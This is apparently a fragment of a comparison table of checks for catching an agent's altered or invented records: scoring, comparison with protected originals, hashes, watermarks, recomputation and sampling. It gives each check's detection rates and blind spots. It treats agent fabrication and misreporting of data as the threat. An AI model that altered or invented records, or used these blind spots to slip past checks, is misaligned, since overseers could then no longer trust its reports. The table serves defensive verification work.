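| Scores for each part | The item in full detail | Catches it if the amount looks odd | May find patterns in invented records | Carlisle: false data found in 44% of trials with spreadsheets, 2% without |
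| Comparison, then judgement | An original the agent can't edit | Always lists it, but a reviewer may pass it | Nothing to compare | Listing follows from the design, and judgement varies widely in tests |
| Hash or signature | A code or key the agent can't reach | Catches it if the amounts should not have changed | Misses it, and the signature is valid | Design of the NIST and C2PA standards |
| Embedded mark | A mark added before the edit | Not suited to a text file; in speech, about 9–10% EER for one replaced word and over 20% below 0.1 seconds | Catches it only if all genuine items carry a mark | Özer and colleagues, without compression or noise |
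| Recomputation | Surviving source records | Catches it | Catches it | Measured for data-entry errors, inferred for fabrication |
| Random sample | Source records for the sample | 5% chance with 10 of 200 rows | One or two figures are usually enough | Calculation |
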